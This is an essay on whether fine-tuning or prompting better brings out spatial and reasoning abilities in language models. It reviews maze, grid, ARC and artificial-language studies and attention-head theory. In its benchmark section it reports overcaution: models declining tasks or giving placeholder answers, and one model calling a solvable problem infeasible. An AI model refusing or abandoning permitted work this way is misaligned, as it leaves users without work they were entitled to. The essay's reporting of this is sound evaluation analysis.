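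The scores in the first column came from a reasonable baseline prompt, with five solved examples of the same length as the question. If someone had fine-tuned GPT-4 to 90% and compared it with that baseline, they would have reported a 52-point gap that a better prompt would have closed. This is one of the clearest examples of why a low few-shot score doesn't show that prompting can't bring out an ability.

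What GPT-4 could already do is less clear, because the prompt gave it a complete method, much as the worked reasoning in the training data did for Llama-8b. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 3 points with the same chain-of-thought instructions, so the method alone was not enough. In the tree version, an outside program did the bookkeeping, so the claim that no prompt works depends on whether such programs count as prompts.

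### The same maze as a list and as a drawing

Rewriting the problem can help as much as rewriting the instructions. The 2026 maze study in which Claude-Haiku-4.5 reached 78% was mainly a comparison of formats. In that study, Li and colleagues, a different team from the one that corrected StepGame, presented mazes in two forms. An adjacency list names every pair of connected cells, for example "(0,0) <--> (0,1)". A drawn grid shows rows of dots and # signs, with a legend. These are the scores on 5 by 5 mazes with no solved examples in the prompt:

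| Model | List, direct answer | List, chain of thought | Drawing, direct answer | Drawing, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 86% | 34% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 30% | 32% | 32% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0% | 78% | 0% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 74% | 16% | 30% |

With a chain of thought, three of the four models did 44 to 52 points better on the list than on the drawing. When the models answered directly, the list gave no advantage, and Gemini did worse on it. Changing only the format or only the instructions would have missed most of the improvement, so it makes sense to search over both together. The fourth model, GPT-5-mini, scored about 30% in every column, and nothing in the study explains why.

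Performance fell on larger mazes. When the mazes were given as lists and the models used a chain of thought, Gemini's score fell from 86% on 5 by 5 mazes to 42% on 9 by 9, where Claude and DeepSeek both fell to 24%. Solved examples did not reliably help. Providing three raised DeepSeek's score on 5 by 5 lists from 14% to 48% when it answered directly, but lowered its score on 6 by 6 lists from 68% to 44% when it used a chain of thought.

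Some details cast doubt on the exact size of these effects. When Claude was given the mazes as lists and answered directly, it scored 0% at every size except 6 by 6, where it scored 28% whether it saw no examples, three or five. A model is unlikely to be able to solve mazes of only one size, so a problem with the answer format or the scoring may have caused some of the zeros. In that case, part of the rise to 78% would come from better-formatted answers. Scoring also required an exact match with a reference path, but some of the mazes have several routes, so correct answers may have been marked wrong. The paper's sample drawing of a grid has no solution, because walls block both ways into the end cell. This is probably a mistake only in the illustration, since Gemini solved a third of the 5 by 5 drawings used in the test.

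Explicit reasoning is also unlikely to have produced the whole gain. A third prompt told the models to give the path first and explain it afterwards. On 5 by 5 lists, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek scored 78%, 74% and 80% this way, about as well as with a chain of thought. A model writes tokens in order, so an explanation written after the path can't help find it. Perhaps the models reasoned first despite the instruction, or perhaps the extra wording about walls and dead ends made the task clearer.

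The researchers also fine-tuned T5, an older and smaller Google model, on 8,000 mazes of one size at a time. On new mazes of the size it had trained on, T5 solved 81% at 5 by 5 and 54% at 9 by 9. Gemini had similar results from a prompt, solving 86% and 42%. Because the models are different, this comparison does not measure the gap between prompting and fine-tuning, but it does show that both methods can solve many of these mazes.

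It is debatable how much of this success reflects spatial reasoning. An adjacency list turns the maze into a network, which a standard search procedure can solve without using left, right, up or down. Gemini's written answers often carried out this kind of search. The low scores on drawings suggest that converting the rows of characters into a network was the harder part.

Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Stuck in the Matrix*, found more direct signs that models misread the input. They asked which quarter of a grid contained an X, with grids as large as 300 by 300. On the largest grids, GPT-4o got 22% right, below the 25% expected from guessing, and two versions of Claude 3.7 got about 60%. The models usually named the quarter that matched the position they had worked out for the X, but that position was wrong. Removing the spaces between the dots improved accuracy, apparently because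 the tokenizer then packed long runs of dots into single tokens, which left less to count. When the grid also showed its centre lines, the Claude models answered almost everything correctly and the OpenAI models got about 80%. Each setting had only ten trials, and the centre lines do part of the task for the model, but removing the spaces adds no information about the answer.

Li and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from their mazes. They doubt that the models represent the maze spatially at all, and think the models rely on methods tied to one format and one style of prompt. Their best evidence is the difference between the results for lists and drawings, because a model with a general map of the maze in its activations should be able to use it with either format. But misreading the drawings would produce the same difference, because the model would then have the wrong map.

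Their other evidence comes from questions about distances. In one test, the models answered four questions about the same maze in a single response, and the fourth repeated the first. Gemini and GPT-5-mini mostly worked the answer out again from the beginning, while Claude often referred to its earlier analysis and DeepSeek gave a short answer. In another test, the models compared distances between the corners and the centre, and earlier answers helped little with the last question. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. The low scores are evidence against a stable map, but the repeated work isn't, because rechecking a path is sensible with or without one. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only behaviour, and that the models may encode the layout without using it consistently.

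### Newer models

*SPACE*, a benchmark from Apple, is a good record of models' spatial abilities in 2024. In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025) answer "Not yet." For it, they adapted 15 tests from research on human and animal cognition, such as recognising a rotated shape, finding a shortcut through a familiar building and completing a maze. Most of the tests have one version with images and another with arrays of characters.

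The models did badly on tasks resembling real navigation. After a first-person video tour of a building, GPT-4o pointed in the right direction 32% of the time, compared with 83% for people and 25% for guessing. Results on the smaller puzzles were more mixed. GPT-4o averaged 40% on the image versions and 65% on the text versions, partly because the text versions of three tests are much easier, with flat shapes in place of solid ones. Even in text, GPT-4o recognised only 42% of rotated shapes and finished 21.5% of mazes, although it located target symbols on a grid almost perfectly. The models did well on questions about the inputs that needed no spatial reasoning, so misreading is unlikely to explain all their errors. Each test used only one detailed prompt, so it is unclear whether other prompts would have worked better.

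Models from about a year later could solve much harder problems from a prompt. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) contains 22 tasks in which a model has to produce coordinates, shapes or sequences of actions, and a program checks the result. The answers are hard to guess. The simplest group of tasks requires exact facts about shapes, such as where to place two lines so that they cut a square into a given set of polygons. The second requires the model to construct an object that meets several conditions, such as a solid with given shadows. The third requires plans, such as how to reshape terrain so that rain collects in certain places. Each model got one prompt without solved examples, and the scores given here are for runs without outside tools.

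| Group of tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact facts about shapes | 49% | 81% | 75% |
| Building objects | 30% | 51% | 52% |
| Planning | 28% | 39% | 50% |
| All 285 items | 35% | 58% | 58% |

GPT-5.2's 58% on these tasks doesn't rule out progress over GPT-4o's 65% on the text puzzles, because most of those puzzles had four answer options and these tasks have almost none. Gemini and GPT-5.2 each scored 89% on cutting up the square. But all three newer models scored zero on levelling terrain, where they had to foresee the effect of several steps. Many of the models' wrong answers were consistent locally but broke a condition on the whole solution.

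Scores depended heavily on how much the model was allowed to write. On the tasks about exact facts, GPT-5.2 scored 4% with a limit of 1,024 tokens, which had to cover both its reasoning and its answer. It scored 76% with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and doubling that limit didn't help. Sonnet rose from 12% to 55% and levelled off at the same limit. An evaluator who set a tight limit would have seen almost complete failure even with a well-worded prompt. Many of those failures may be answers that were cut short. Either way, a claim that no prompt works should state the output limit as part of the search budget.

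Many of GPT-5.2's remaining failures are also weak evidence about its skill. A second OpenAI model sorted the low-scoring attempts by type and classified 68% of GPT-5.2's as declining the task or returning an empty or placeholder answer. In one case, a model called a problem with a few dozen points infeasible and did not try. A different prompt might have led it to try. When GPT-5.2 had a code interpreter and web search, the share fell to 44%. Tools also raised scores by 36 to 56 points on a task that a standard geometry library can do in one call, although in that case the library supplies much of the spatial ability.

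### What the success of post-trained models leaves open

These results show that some language models can do demanding spatial tasks from a prompt. They do not show that fine-tuning was unnecessary, because companies fine-tune frontier models heavily before releasing them. Vira and Harris ran all three models at their highest reasoning settings, which use long written reasoning that reinforcement learning had strengthened. GPT-4 and Davinci, which improved so much on StepGame, had also been trained to follow instructions.

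Suppose a base model fails on mazes under every prompt. Its maker then trains it on a million puzzles, including some mazes, and the finished model solves mazes from a one-line prompt. Prompting is enough for the finished model, but the base model needed fine-tuning first, as in AlphaMaze. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the base model needed that training or only a slightly better prompt.

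Gemini-3-Pro's success on the walker's routes has no bearing on whether some prompt would have worked for Llama-8b, and it does not settle the question for Gemini's own base model. To settle that, researchers would have to run the same search for prompts on both the base and finished models, and know whether the training in between included spatial tasks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the base versions of these models or full lists of their training data.

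### Fine-tuning as a preview of stronger models

Open base models allow a cleaner comparison. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used OpenLLaMA base models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, along with snapshots saved during their pre-training. They tested each snapshot on the same task with a few-shot prompt and after fine-tuning. None of their tasks was spatial, so the results apply to mazes and grids only by analogy, but they offer an explanation of how a weak model can need training for something that a stronger one does from a prompt.

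The researchers plotted accuracy against pre-training loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of ordinary text. It describes a snapshot's general strength better than its size does. With few-shot prompts, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below some value, and then began to climb. They describe this shape with the formula

accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pre-training loss, B is the floor, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the climb begins. On the plot, E is an elbow.

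After fine-tuning, the curve had the same shape, but its elbow sat at a higher loss, meaning a weaker model. More training examples moved the elbow further. In an invented example, the elbow is at a loss of 1.8 with prompting and 2.0 after fine-tuning, and below the elbow the score rises 100 points for each unit the loss falls. A snapshot with a loss of 1.9 is then at its floor with prompting and 10 points above it after fine-tuning. A tester would say this snapshot has an ability that only training reveals. A somewhat stronger snapshot, with a loss of 1.7, is already 10 points above the floor with prompting alone.

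The next step was to describe how the elbow moves with the number of training examples, D. A power of the logarithm fitted well:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The researchers estimated the constants k, α and C, together with A and B, from many fine-tuning runs on data sets of different sizes. To forecast where prompting will start to work, they set D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt, so they treat a prompt with five examples as equivalent to fine-tuning on five examples.

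They made these forecasts using only snapshots of the smallest model, all of which performed at or near chance when prompted. They then checked the forecasts against the larger models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Error of the forecast | How far ahead it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 0.041 | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
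| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 0.003 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.064 | 2.3 times |

The errors are in nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The researchers counted any error within 0.1 nats as a success, which is a fairly generous margin. When they applied the method to a hard programming benchmark, it predicted an elbow 0.15 nats beyond the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching the elbow would take a model of roughly 325 billion parameters. No such model exists to check that forecast.

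The fits are also fragile. When the researchers left out the three smallest training sets, the error on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.003 to 0.99 nats, which makes the forecast useless. The elbow's movement seems much better supported than the formula, since it appeared on all the benchmarks and, where the researchers compared model sizes, in all three.

Snell and colleagues used MMLU to test whether other methods could move the elbow. Going from no examples in the prompt to five hardly moved it. A soft prompt of eight trained vectors hardly moved it either, although it improved the models that were already past the elbow. LoRA moved the elbow about as far as full fine-tuning did, even at rank 1, where each trained matrix is a single row or column. This is some evidence that changing the weights, even in a very restricted way, does something that these prompts cannot. But longer soft prompts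 trained badly, and the experiment did not test prompts with hundreds of examples. Snell and colleagues say they do not know whether fine-tuning surfaces latent abilities or speeds up a change that more pre-training would have brought about.

The spatial results are consistent with a moving elbow. On the turning walker's routes, the tiny BART-base failed even after training, Flan-T5-large and Llama-8b needed training to do well, and Gemini-3-Pro needed only a prompt. The curves would predict this order, but the models differ in design, data and post-training as well as in strength, and Flan-T5-large did better after training than the much larger Llama-8b. A proper test would fine-tune and prompt successive snapshots of one base model on the same mazes. If the elbow moved there too, then when no prompt brings out a maze ability in one snapshot, an ordinary prompt might be enough after only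 a few times more pre-training.

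## The same examples in the prompt and in the training data

Most of the spatial experiments use far more examples for fine-tuning than for prompting. Llama-8b had one worked route in its prompt and 3,000 in training, and the small AlphaMaze model trained on half a million mazes. The differences in performance could come from the extra examples as easily as from the change in weights. A fairer comparison gives a model the same examples in the prompt and in training. Several teams have done this, mostly on tasks that have little to do with space, and which method does better depends on the number of examples and the type of test question.

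### A training set made from one puzzle

The closest thing to a spatial case is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of grids. The same unstated rule, such as mirroring a shape or filling in enclosed areas, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and gets credit only if every cell is right.

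Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained a language model briefly on the examples of one puzzle, let it answer that puzzle, and started again from the original weights for the next. A handful of pairs is a very small training set, so they turned it into many small tasks by leaving out one pair at a time. Take a puzzle with three example pairs, A, B and C. In one task the model sees A and B and has to produce the second grid of C. In another it sees A and C and has to complete B. If x_j and y_j are the two grids of pair j, the task is

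d_j = (all pairs except j, then x_j) → y_j

The researchers also shuffled the order of the pairs and added copies of each task with the grids rotated or flipped, or with the colours swapped, because most rules still hold after these changes. This produced up to 250 tasks per puzzle. They trained a separate LoRA adapter of rank 128 for each puzzle, making two passes over its tasks. Training and answering took about seven minutes per puzzle on one graphics processor. The prompt for the real question still contained all the example pairs, so the training was in addition to few-shot prompting.

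An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 18.3% of 400 public puzzles with the examples in its prompt and 47.1% after test-time training. The researchers had already fine-tuned it on thousands of kinds of artificial grid puzzle. Some of the 29-point gain came from voting. The trained model answered several rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle, and a vote among the answers picked the final two. A prompted model could use voting too, since it doesn't require changing any weights.

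A smaller experiment, with a 1-billion-parameter model and 80 puzzles, shows which parts of the method mattered:

| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt only | 5 |
| Full test-time training | 29 |
| Without rotated, flipped or recoloured copies | 13 |
| Training on single pairs, with no other examples alongside | 18 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |

(The paper prints the first two figures as percentages, but the drops it reports only make sense if they are numbers of puzzles. Elsewhere it gives a gain of 27.5 points, which would put the first figure at 7.)

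The third row is the closest to a matched comparison. The altered copies add information that was not in the prompt, because the researchers made them knowing that a rule usually still works when every grid is rotated. Without these copies, the gain shrinks from 24 puzzles to 8, or to 6 if the baseline was 7. This smaller gain is between 1.4 and 2 standard errors if the runs are independent, so training on exactly the same examples is likely, but not certain, to help on ARC.

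Test-time training spread quickly among people working on these puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's competition, describes it as a dominant approach among entries based on language models. The report attributes its success to many small building blocks in the weights, which a few steps of training recombine. On that view, the ability was mostly latent. The explanation is plausible, but a model that has already trained on thousands of artificial puzzles is a poor test of it. Stronger models may also need test-time training less. Akyürek and colleagues list a score of 82.8% for OpenAI's o3 on the same public puzzles.

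### Ten examples used both ways

Akyürek and colleagues ran a cleaner test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks in ordinary language. Sentences can't be rotated, so the test used no altered copies and no voting. For each task, the researchers drew ten solved examples and gave the same ten to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in its prompt and in training. They had not fine-tuned the model beforehand, and they repeated the test with five different draws of examples.

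| Use of the ten examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9% |
| In the prompt | 50.5% |
| In training, as single question-and-answer pairs | 51.5% |
| In training, leaving one out at a time | 57.8% |

The standard errors average 0.4 points, so the 7.3-point advantage of the last row over the prompt is not due to chance. Format can't explain much of it either, because ten solved examples in the prompt show the format well enough. Ordinary training on the ten pairs scored only one point higher than putting them in the prompt. This small difference is consistent with the forecasts of Snell and colleagues, which treat a prompt with a few examples as equivalent to fine-tuning on the same number. The larger gain came from training the model to use examples of the task, which were in its prompt again at test time.

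Results varied widely around the average. Twelve of the tasks improved by at least two points, and two got worse by at least that much. A few tasks, including one about completing sequences of brackets, improved by 20 to 50 points. The score for evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that training helps with structural patterns and does little for step-by-step calculation, though they leave the question open.

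The model had to answer directly, with no written steps, in every condition, which is an important limit. A chain-of-thought prompt with a full method raised GPT-4's score on StepGame by about 40 points, so a better prompt might well recover 7 points here. The experiment establishes a gap only for prompts with ten examples and no reasoning.

Since both methods had the same information, the extra accuracy must come from using it better. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a bound on this gain. If the examples are independent draws from one task, and they all fit in the context and stay available there, fine-tuning on them can add no more than the model loses by failing to use what its context holds. Any advantage of fine-tuning is therefore a minimum estimate of that loss. Under these assumptions, the 7.3-point gap reflects the model's failure to make full use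 of its context, but the bound is on information rather than percentages of correct answers, so it doesn't directly convert the gap into an amount of loss.

### The city that no example names

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five large cities, including Paris and Tokyo, code names like "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on short questions and answers about the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one. The examples never stated what the model had to learn, which was the city each code name stood for. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded city, so that no nearby city would reveal the answer. The researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances and rounded them to the nearest hundred.

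After training on 5,045 such examples per city, the model could name the city a code stood for 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It also did well on questions that needed a further step, such as identifying a common food in the coded city. With four dishes from neighbouring countries as wrong options, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. The training data contained no questions about a city's name or its food, so the model can't have learned the answers along with the format.

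Treutlein and colleagues put 10, 100 or 200 of the examples about one coded city in GPT-3.5's prompt, choosing those that involved the most populous known cities. They reported the best of the three results, which was no better than the baseline.

The prompt had 200 examples and the training data had 5,045, so the comparison isn't matched. But the shortage of examples is probably not why the prompt failed. About half of the 200 examples would give distances, with random errors that have a standard deviation of roughly 120 kilometres. A person with a map and a calculator could combine 100 such distances to place the city within about 20 kilometres, which is close enough to recognise Paris. Even five distances would typically narrow the location to an area roughly 150 kilometres across. Going from 10 examples to 200 also made little or no difference across the researchers' tasks, which is what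 we would expect if the model could not combine the examples.

The more serious handicap was that the model had to name the city immediately. Treutlein and colleagues did not allow a chain of thought or try to find a good prompt, because they mainly wanted to know whether training could produce such inferences. GPT-3.5 therefore had to do the whole calculation without writing out any steps, whereas training spread it over thousands of small adjustments to the weights. GPT-4o, a stronger model, did better with examples in the prompt but still did worse than fine-tuning. I doubt the gap would persist for a model that reasons at length before answering.

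The result also doesn't hold for every hidden rule. When the examples were inputs and outputs of a simple arithmetic function, GPT-3.5 could learn something about the function from seeing them in the prompt, though less than from being trained on them.

### Hundreds of examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompts are short partly because earlier models had little room for examples. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, while GPT-4o accepts about 128,000. Prompts with hundreds or even thousands of examples can do substantially better than prompts with a few, according to *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, by Agarwal and colleagues (2024), as cited in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025). *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found across 18 datasets that careful selection of examples matters less once there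 is room for many. The main problem becomes having enough examples, and adding artificial ones where real ones ran out improved results by 5%.

The spatial experiments described earlier used at most a handful of examples in the prompt, so they did not test this option. It would not always be practical. If a worked route takes 300 tokens, the 3,000 routes that Llama-8b trained on would take 900,000 tokens, about seven times GPT-4o's limit. AlphaMaze's half a million solutions are far too many for any such prompt.

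A model also may not be able to use all the examples that fit in its context. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, put the test questions and their answers in the prompt, so that a model only had to find and copy the right answer. Accuracy was very high, but no model got everything right. In nearly all their fine-tuning runs, however, the model reproduced its training answers perfectly.

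### Facts that a model can use only from the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found large differences in the opposite direction. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on made-up facts, so that it could not know the answers from pre-training. One set of 3,600 examples describes fictional celebrities, for instance by naming a person and then the film she directed. In the test, the model sees the description and has to name the person.

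With the entire set in its prompt, Gemini answered almost all of these reversed questions correctly. After fine-tuning on the set, it got almost none right, though guessing among the four options would have got about a quarter right. The training data included a second group of celebrities whose descriptions sometimes came before their names, and the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had seen after a description. Like the earlier below-chance score, this one reflects a learned habit, but someone who tested only the fine-tuned model would conclude that it could not reverse a simple statement.

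Prompting also outperformed fine-tuning, by a smaller margin, on a larger set of 2,200 short documents about made-up categories and their properties. The researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model did worse with longer contexts, so prompting did better with less data. The two methods differed little on the hardest questions, which were about categories that the training data barely mentioned.

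The advantage of prompting depended on the model and the wording. With a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Gemini, fine-tuning beat prompting on some kinds of question, including simple logical deductions. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made prompting much worse. Most of the gaps between fine-tuning and prompting on spatial tasks were found in models of about this size or smaller, which are poor at learning from a prompt.

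Fine-tuning often did better than prompting once the researchers added inferences to the training data. To produce these, they had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write out what followed from them, including the reversed statements. The inferences added no new facts, so the earlier failure came from how the data presented the facts. Sidhu and Hockenmaier saw something similar with their grid routes, where training on answers with written steps helped but training on bare answers hurt performance.

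Facts about celebrities are rather unlike a skill such as following a route, so the most relevant part of Lampinen and colleagues' work here is a preliminary experiment on a procedure. They invented an operation on formulas that resembles taking a derivative but follows odd rules, such as turning b^x into x^b and "sin" into "meep". The model saw worked examples, either in its prompt or in training, and then had to transform new formulas. Prompting did better when there were few examples. Adding more to the prompt made little difference, but fine-tuning kept improving as the number of examples grew.

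### An artificial language, learned both ways

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on 18 open base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They argue that earlier results conflict because many studies compared the methods unfairly. Some gave fine-tuning more examples or a different model, while others stopped training after one or a few passes over the data.

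The task is to learn an artificial language from sample strings. The strings are generated by a grammar with random choices, in which one symbol may become either 31 or 123, for example. The model gets between 1 and 1,024 strings and no instructions. The researchers either put as many of the strings as fit into the prompt or fine-tune all the model's weights on them.

The test avoids the problem of answer format because the model doesn't have to write anything. The researchers check whether the model gives a higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with a single mistake. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random valid string above a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect knowledge of the language gives 1.

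After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged from 0.59 (Llama 3) to 0.78 (Qwen and Mistral). Most models also scored higher with fine-tuning than with prompting when both used the same number of strings, and the gap grew with the number of strings. Prompting came close to fine-tuning for Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

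Fine-tuning's lead disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five rules of the grammar and asked the models to recognise strings from the new languages. Fine-tuned and prompted models performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. So fine-tuning was better at teaching the models exactly what the examples had in common, but it didn't give them a more general skill.

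Fine-tuning and prompting used the same strings, but fine-tuning went over them up to 50 times, and Llama 3 models typically reached their best score after 37 passes. Repeating the strings in the prompt made results worse. Part of fine-tuning's remaining advantage therefore comes from processing the same examples many times, which prompting did not usefully replicate. The prompts also did not describe the grammar, and the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a post-trained model given the rules might do much better.

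Ghosh and colleagues also kept the grammar the same but wrote the strings in tokens that rarely appeared in the models' pre-training data. Prompting did worst with these tokens, while fine-tuning still worked well. This result is relevant to AlphaMaze because Dao and Vu wrote their mazes in tokens they had designed themselves, which would make prompting unusually weak even for a model that could solve mazes written another way.

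### Separating the method from the number of examples

Let P(k) be a model's accuracy with k examples in the prompt, and T(n) its accuracy after training on n examples. A typical published gap is T(n) − P(k), with n much larger than k. There are two ways to split it:

T(n) − P(k) = [T(n) − T(k)] + [T(k) − P(k)]

T(n) − P(k) = [P(n) − P(k)] + [T(n) − P(n)]

In each line, the first bracket is the effect of having more examples and the second is the difference between the methods on equal data. The first line compares the methods at the small number of examples and the second at the large number, which can give very different answers. For example, a hypothetical model might score 30% with ten examples in the prompt and 32% after training on the same ten. With 1,000 examples, it might score 40% from the prompt and 85% after training. The usual comparison, between ten examples in the prompt and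 1,000 in training, gives a gap of 55 points. The difference between the methods is 2 points when both use ten examples and 45 points when both use 1,000.

The experiments suggest that real gaps often behave this way. With ten examples, training beat prompting by 7.3 points on BIG-Bench Hard. With few examples of the invented derivative, training did worse than prompting, but it kept improving with more examples after prompting had stopped. Its advantage in the artificial languages also grew with more examples. If the spatial tasks follow the same pattern, most of Llama-8b's 55-point gain on the turning walker's routes depends on having thousands of examples. Those examples would probably not have helped nearly as much in a prompt, even if they had fitted.

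The remaining advantage of fine-tuning is mainly in learning one narrow kind of problem from many examples. Most of the spatial experiments test exactly this, because the same program generated the training and test items. When the test items are less like the examples, the advantage can disappear, as with the altered grammars, or reverse, as with the celebrities. The hidden cities experiment is an exception, but the model in it could not write out its reasoning.

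Researchers could test this directly and inexpensively on a spatial task. They could train Llama-8b on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 of the walker's routes, and separately put the same routes, with the same written steps, in its prompt, up to as many as fit. Comparing the results at each number of examples would show how many of the 55 points come from the method.

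## Why a change of weights can do what a prompt cannot

When researchers used the same examples for both methods, fine-tuning often did better than prompting, especially with many examples. This may be partly due to how transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, process a prompt. Theorists have proved several limits on what a prompt can do while the weights stay fixed. But most of the proofs concern a single layer, specially built networks or extremely long texts, so they explain less about why a real model fails on a maze than the papers' titles suggest.

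### The limit for one attention head

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part contains several heads that work in parallel, and it passes information to each token from the tokens before it. A small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token's result separately.

A head uses its weights to turn the current token into a vector called a query, q. It turns every token it can draw on into a key, k_j, and a value, v_j. The match between query and key gives a score, s_j = q · k_j (times a fixed scaling factor). The head converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and its output t is the weighted average of the values:

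w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_r)

t = Σ w_j v_j

Now put a prompt in front of the text and keep the query fixed. Let Z be the sum of exp(s_j) over the original tokens and P the same sum over the prompt's tokens. The prompt takes a share a = P / (P + Z) of the attention, and each original token keeps

exp(s_j) / (P + Z) = (1 − a) · w_j

If v_p is the average value of the prompt's tokens, weighted by attention, the output becomes

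new output = a · v_p + (1 − a) · t

So the prompt shrinks the attention weights on all the original tokens by the same factor and pushes the output towards v_p. The ratio between any two of those weights is exp(s_j − s_k), which doesn't depend on the prompt. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives this result and confirms it in the first layer of Meta's LLaMA.

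Suppose a maze cell's token can attend to only two others, the cell to its left and the cell above it, and an attention head gives them attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If a prompt takes half the attention, those weights fall to 0.4 and 0.1, but the ratio is still 4 to 1. Fine-tuning can change the scores that determine this ratio by changing the model weights that produce the queries and keys. Reversing the ratio to 1 to 4 requires shifting the difference between the two scores by 2 ln 4, or about 2.8.

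The ratio matters if the model has to work out whether the cell above is open. Suppose an open cell has the value +1, a wall has the value −1, and a positive output means that the cell above is open. If the left cell is open and the upper one is a wall, the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is wrong. If the left cell is a wall and the upper one is open, the output is −0.6, which is also wrong. A prompt can correct the first output only if the prompt's average value is negative, and the second only if it is positive. The query and the prompt are the same for both grids, so the average is too, and no prompt can correct both outputs. Training can correct both by reversing the ratio.

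A longer prompt can push the output in more directions. In prefix-tuning, a stronger variant of the soft prompt, researchers train vectors at the start of every layer and not only at the input. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) notes that once a prefix has as many vectors as an attention head has dimensions, it can in principle push the head's output in any direction. Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes use few of these directions, because attention spreads over their vectors in nearly the same way whatever the input. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) also reports that extra length stopped improving results at about 200 vectors for summarizing text and 10 for turning tables into sentences.

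### What a prefix can bring out

A real layer has many heads, and one may already attend to the cell above. A prompt would then only have to push the later layers towards using that head's output. Petrov and colleagues tested this idea on very small transformers they trained on sequences of ten digits.

A network with one layer and one attention head learned to sort digits in ascending order and got 91% of sequences right. Fine-tuning all its weights to sort in descending order brought it to 85%, while training a one-vector prefix for the same task left it at 0%. The original network attended to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that order as fine-tuning did.

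A network with four heads learned four tasks at once: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to every digit, and adding two to every digit. Nothing in the input showed which task to do, so the network performed one more or less at random and scored about 25% on each. A trained prefix selected one of these skills, which were already in the weights, and raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%.

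In a deeper network trained on the same four tasks, a ten-vector prefix also made the network sort the digits and then add one, a combination it had never seen, with 93% accuracy. The prefix scored only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. In a similar network, a rank-1 LoRA update reached 92% on this counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%, so the number of parameters can't explain the difference.

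The LoRA update changed only the MLPs, not the weights that produce queries and keys. It could still change where later heads attend, because each MLP alters the vectors that the next layer turns into queries and keys. Changing a head's query and key weights directly is therefore only one of several ways fine-tuning can do what a prefix can't.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills from pre-training but can't teach a completely new one. If a trained prefix fails, they add, the model probably lacks one of the key skills. On that reading, an ability that no prefix brings out is more likely missing than latent. But a prefix can also fail because its training went wrong, as happened with the longer soft prompts of Snell and colleagues. Petrov and colleagues also acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems, and their experiments give little evidence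 about what counts as new for a large model, which has seen counting, sorting and maps in many forms.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a related conclusion without relying on attention heads. They treat a trained network as a Bayesian predictor, which assigns a prior probability to each kind of text in its training data and updates these probabilities on the prompt. Suppose # meant a wall in 99% of a model's training mazes and the path in 1%. If each solved example in the prompt is ten times as likely under the rarer rule, three examples turn odds of 99 to 1 against that rule into odds of about 10 to 1 in favour. A rule with a prior probability of zero stays at zero after any number of examples, and only a change of weights can introduce it. How closely a large language model follows this ideal is an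 empirical question.

### Where the limit weakens

The fixed ratios hold for one layer with a fixed query. A prompt can change attention in the next layer, because the push it gives in the first layer alters the vectors that reach the second. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. If the prompt takes the same share a from every token in the first layer, the second-layer score between token i and token j becomes

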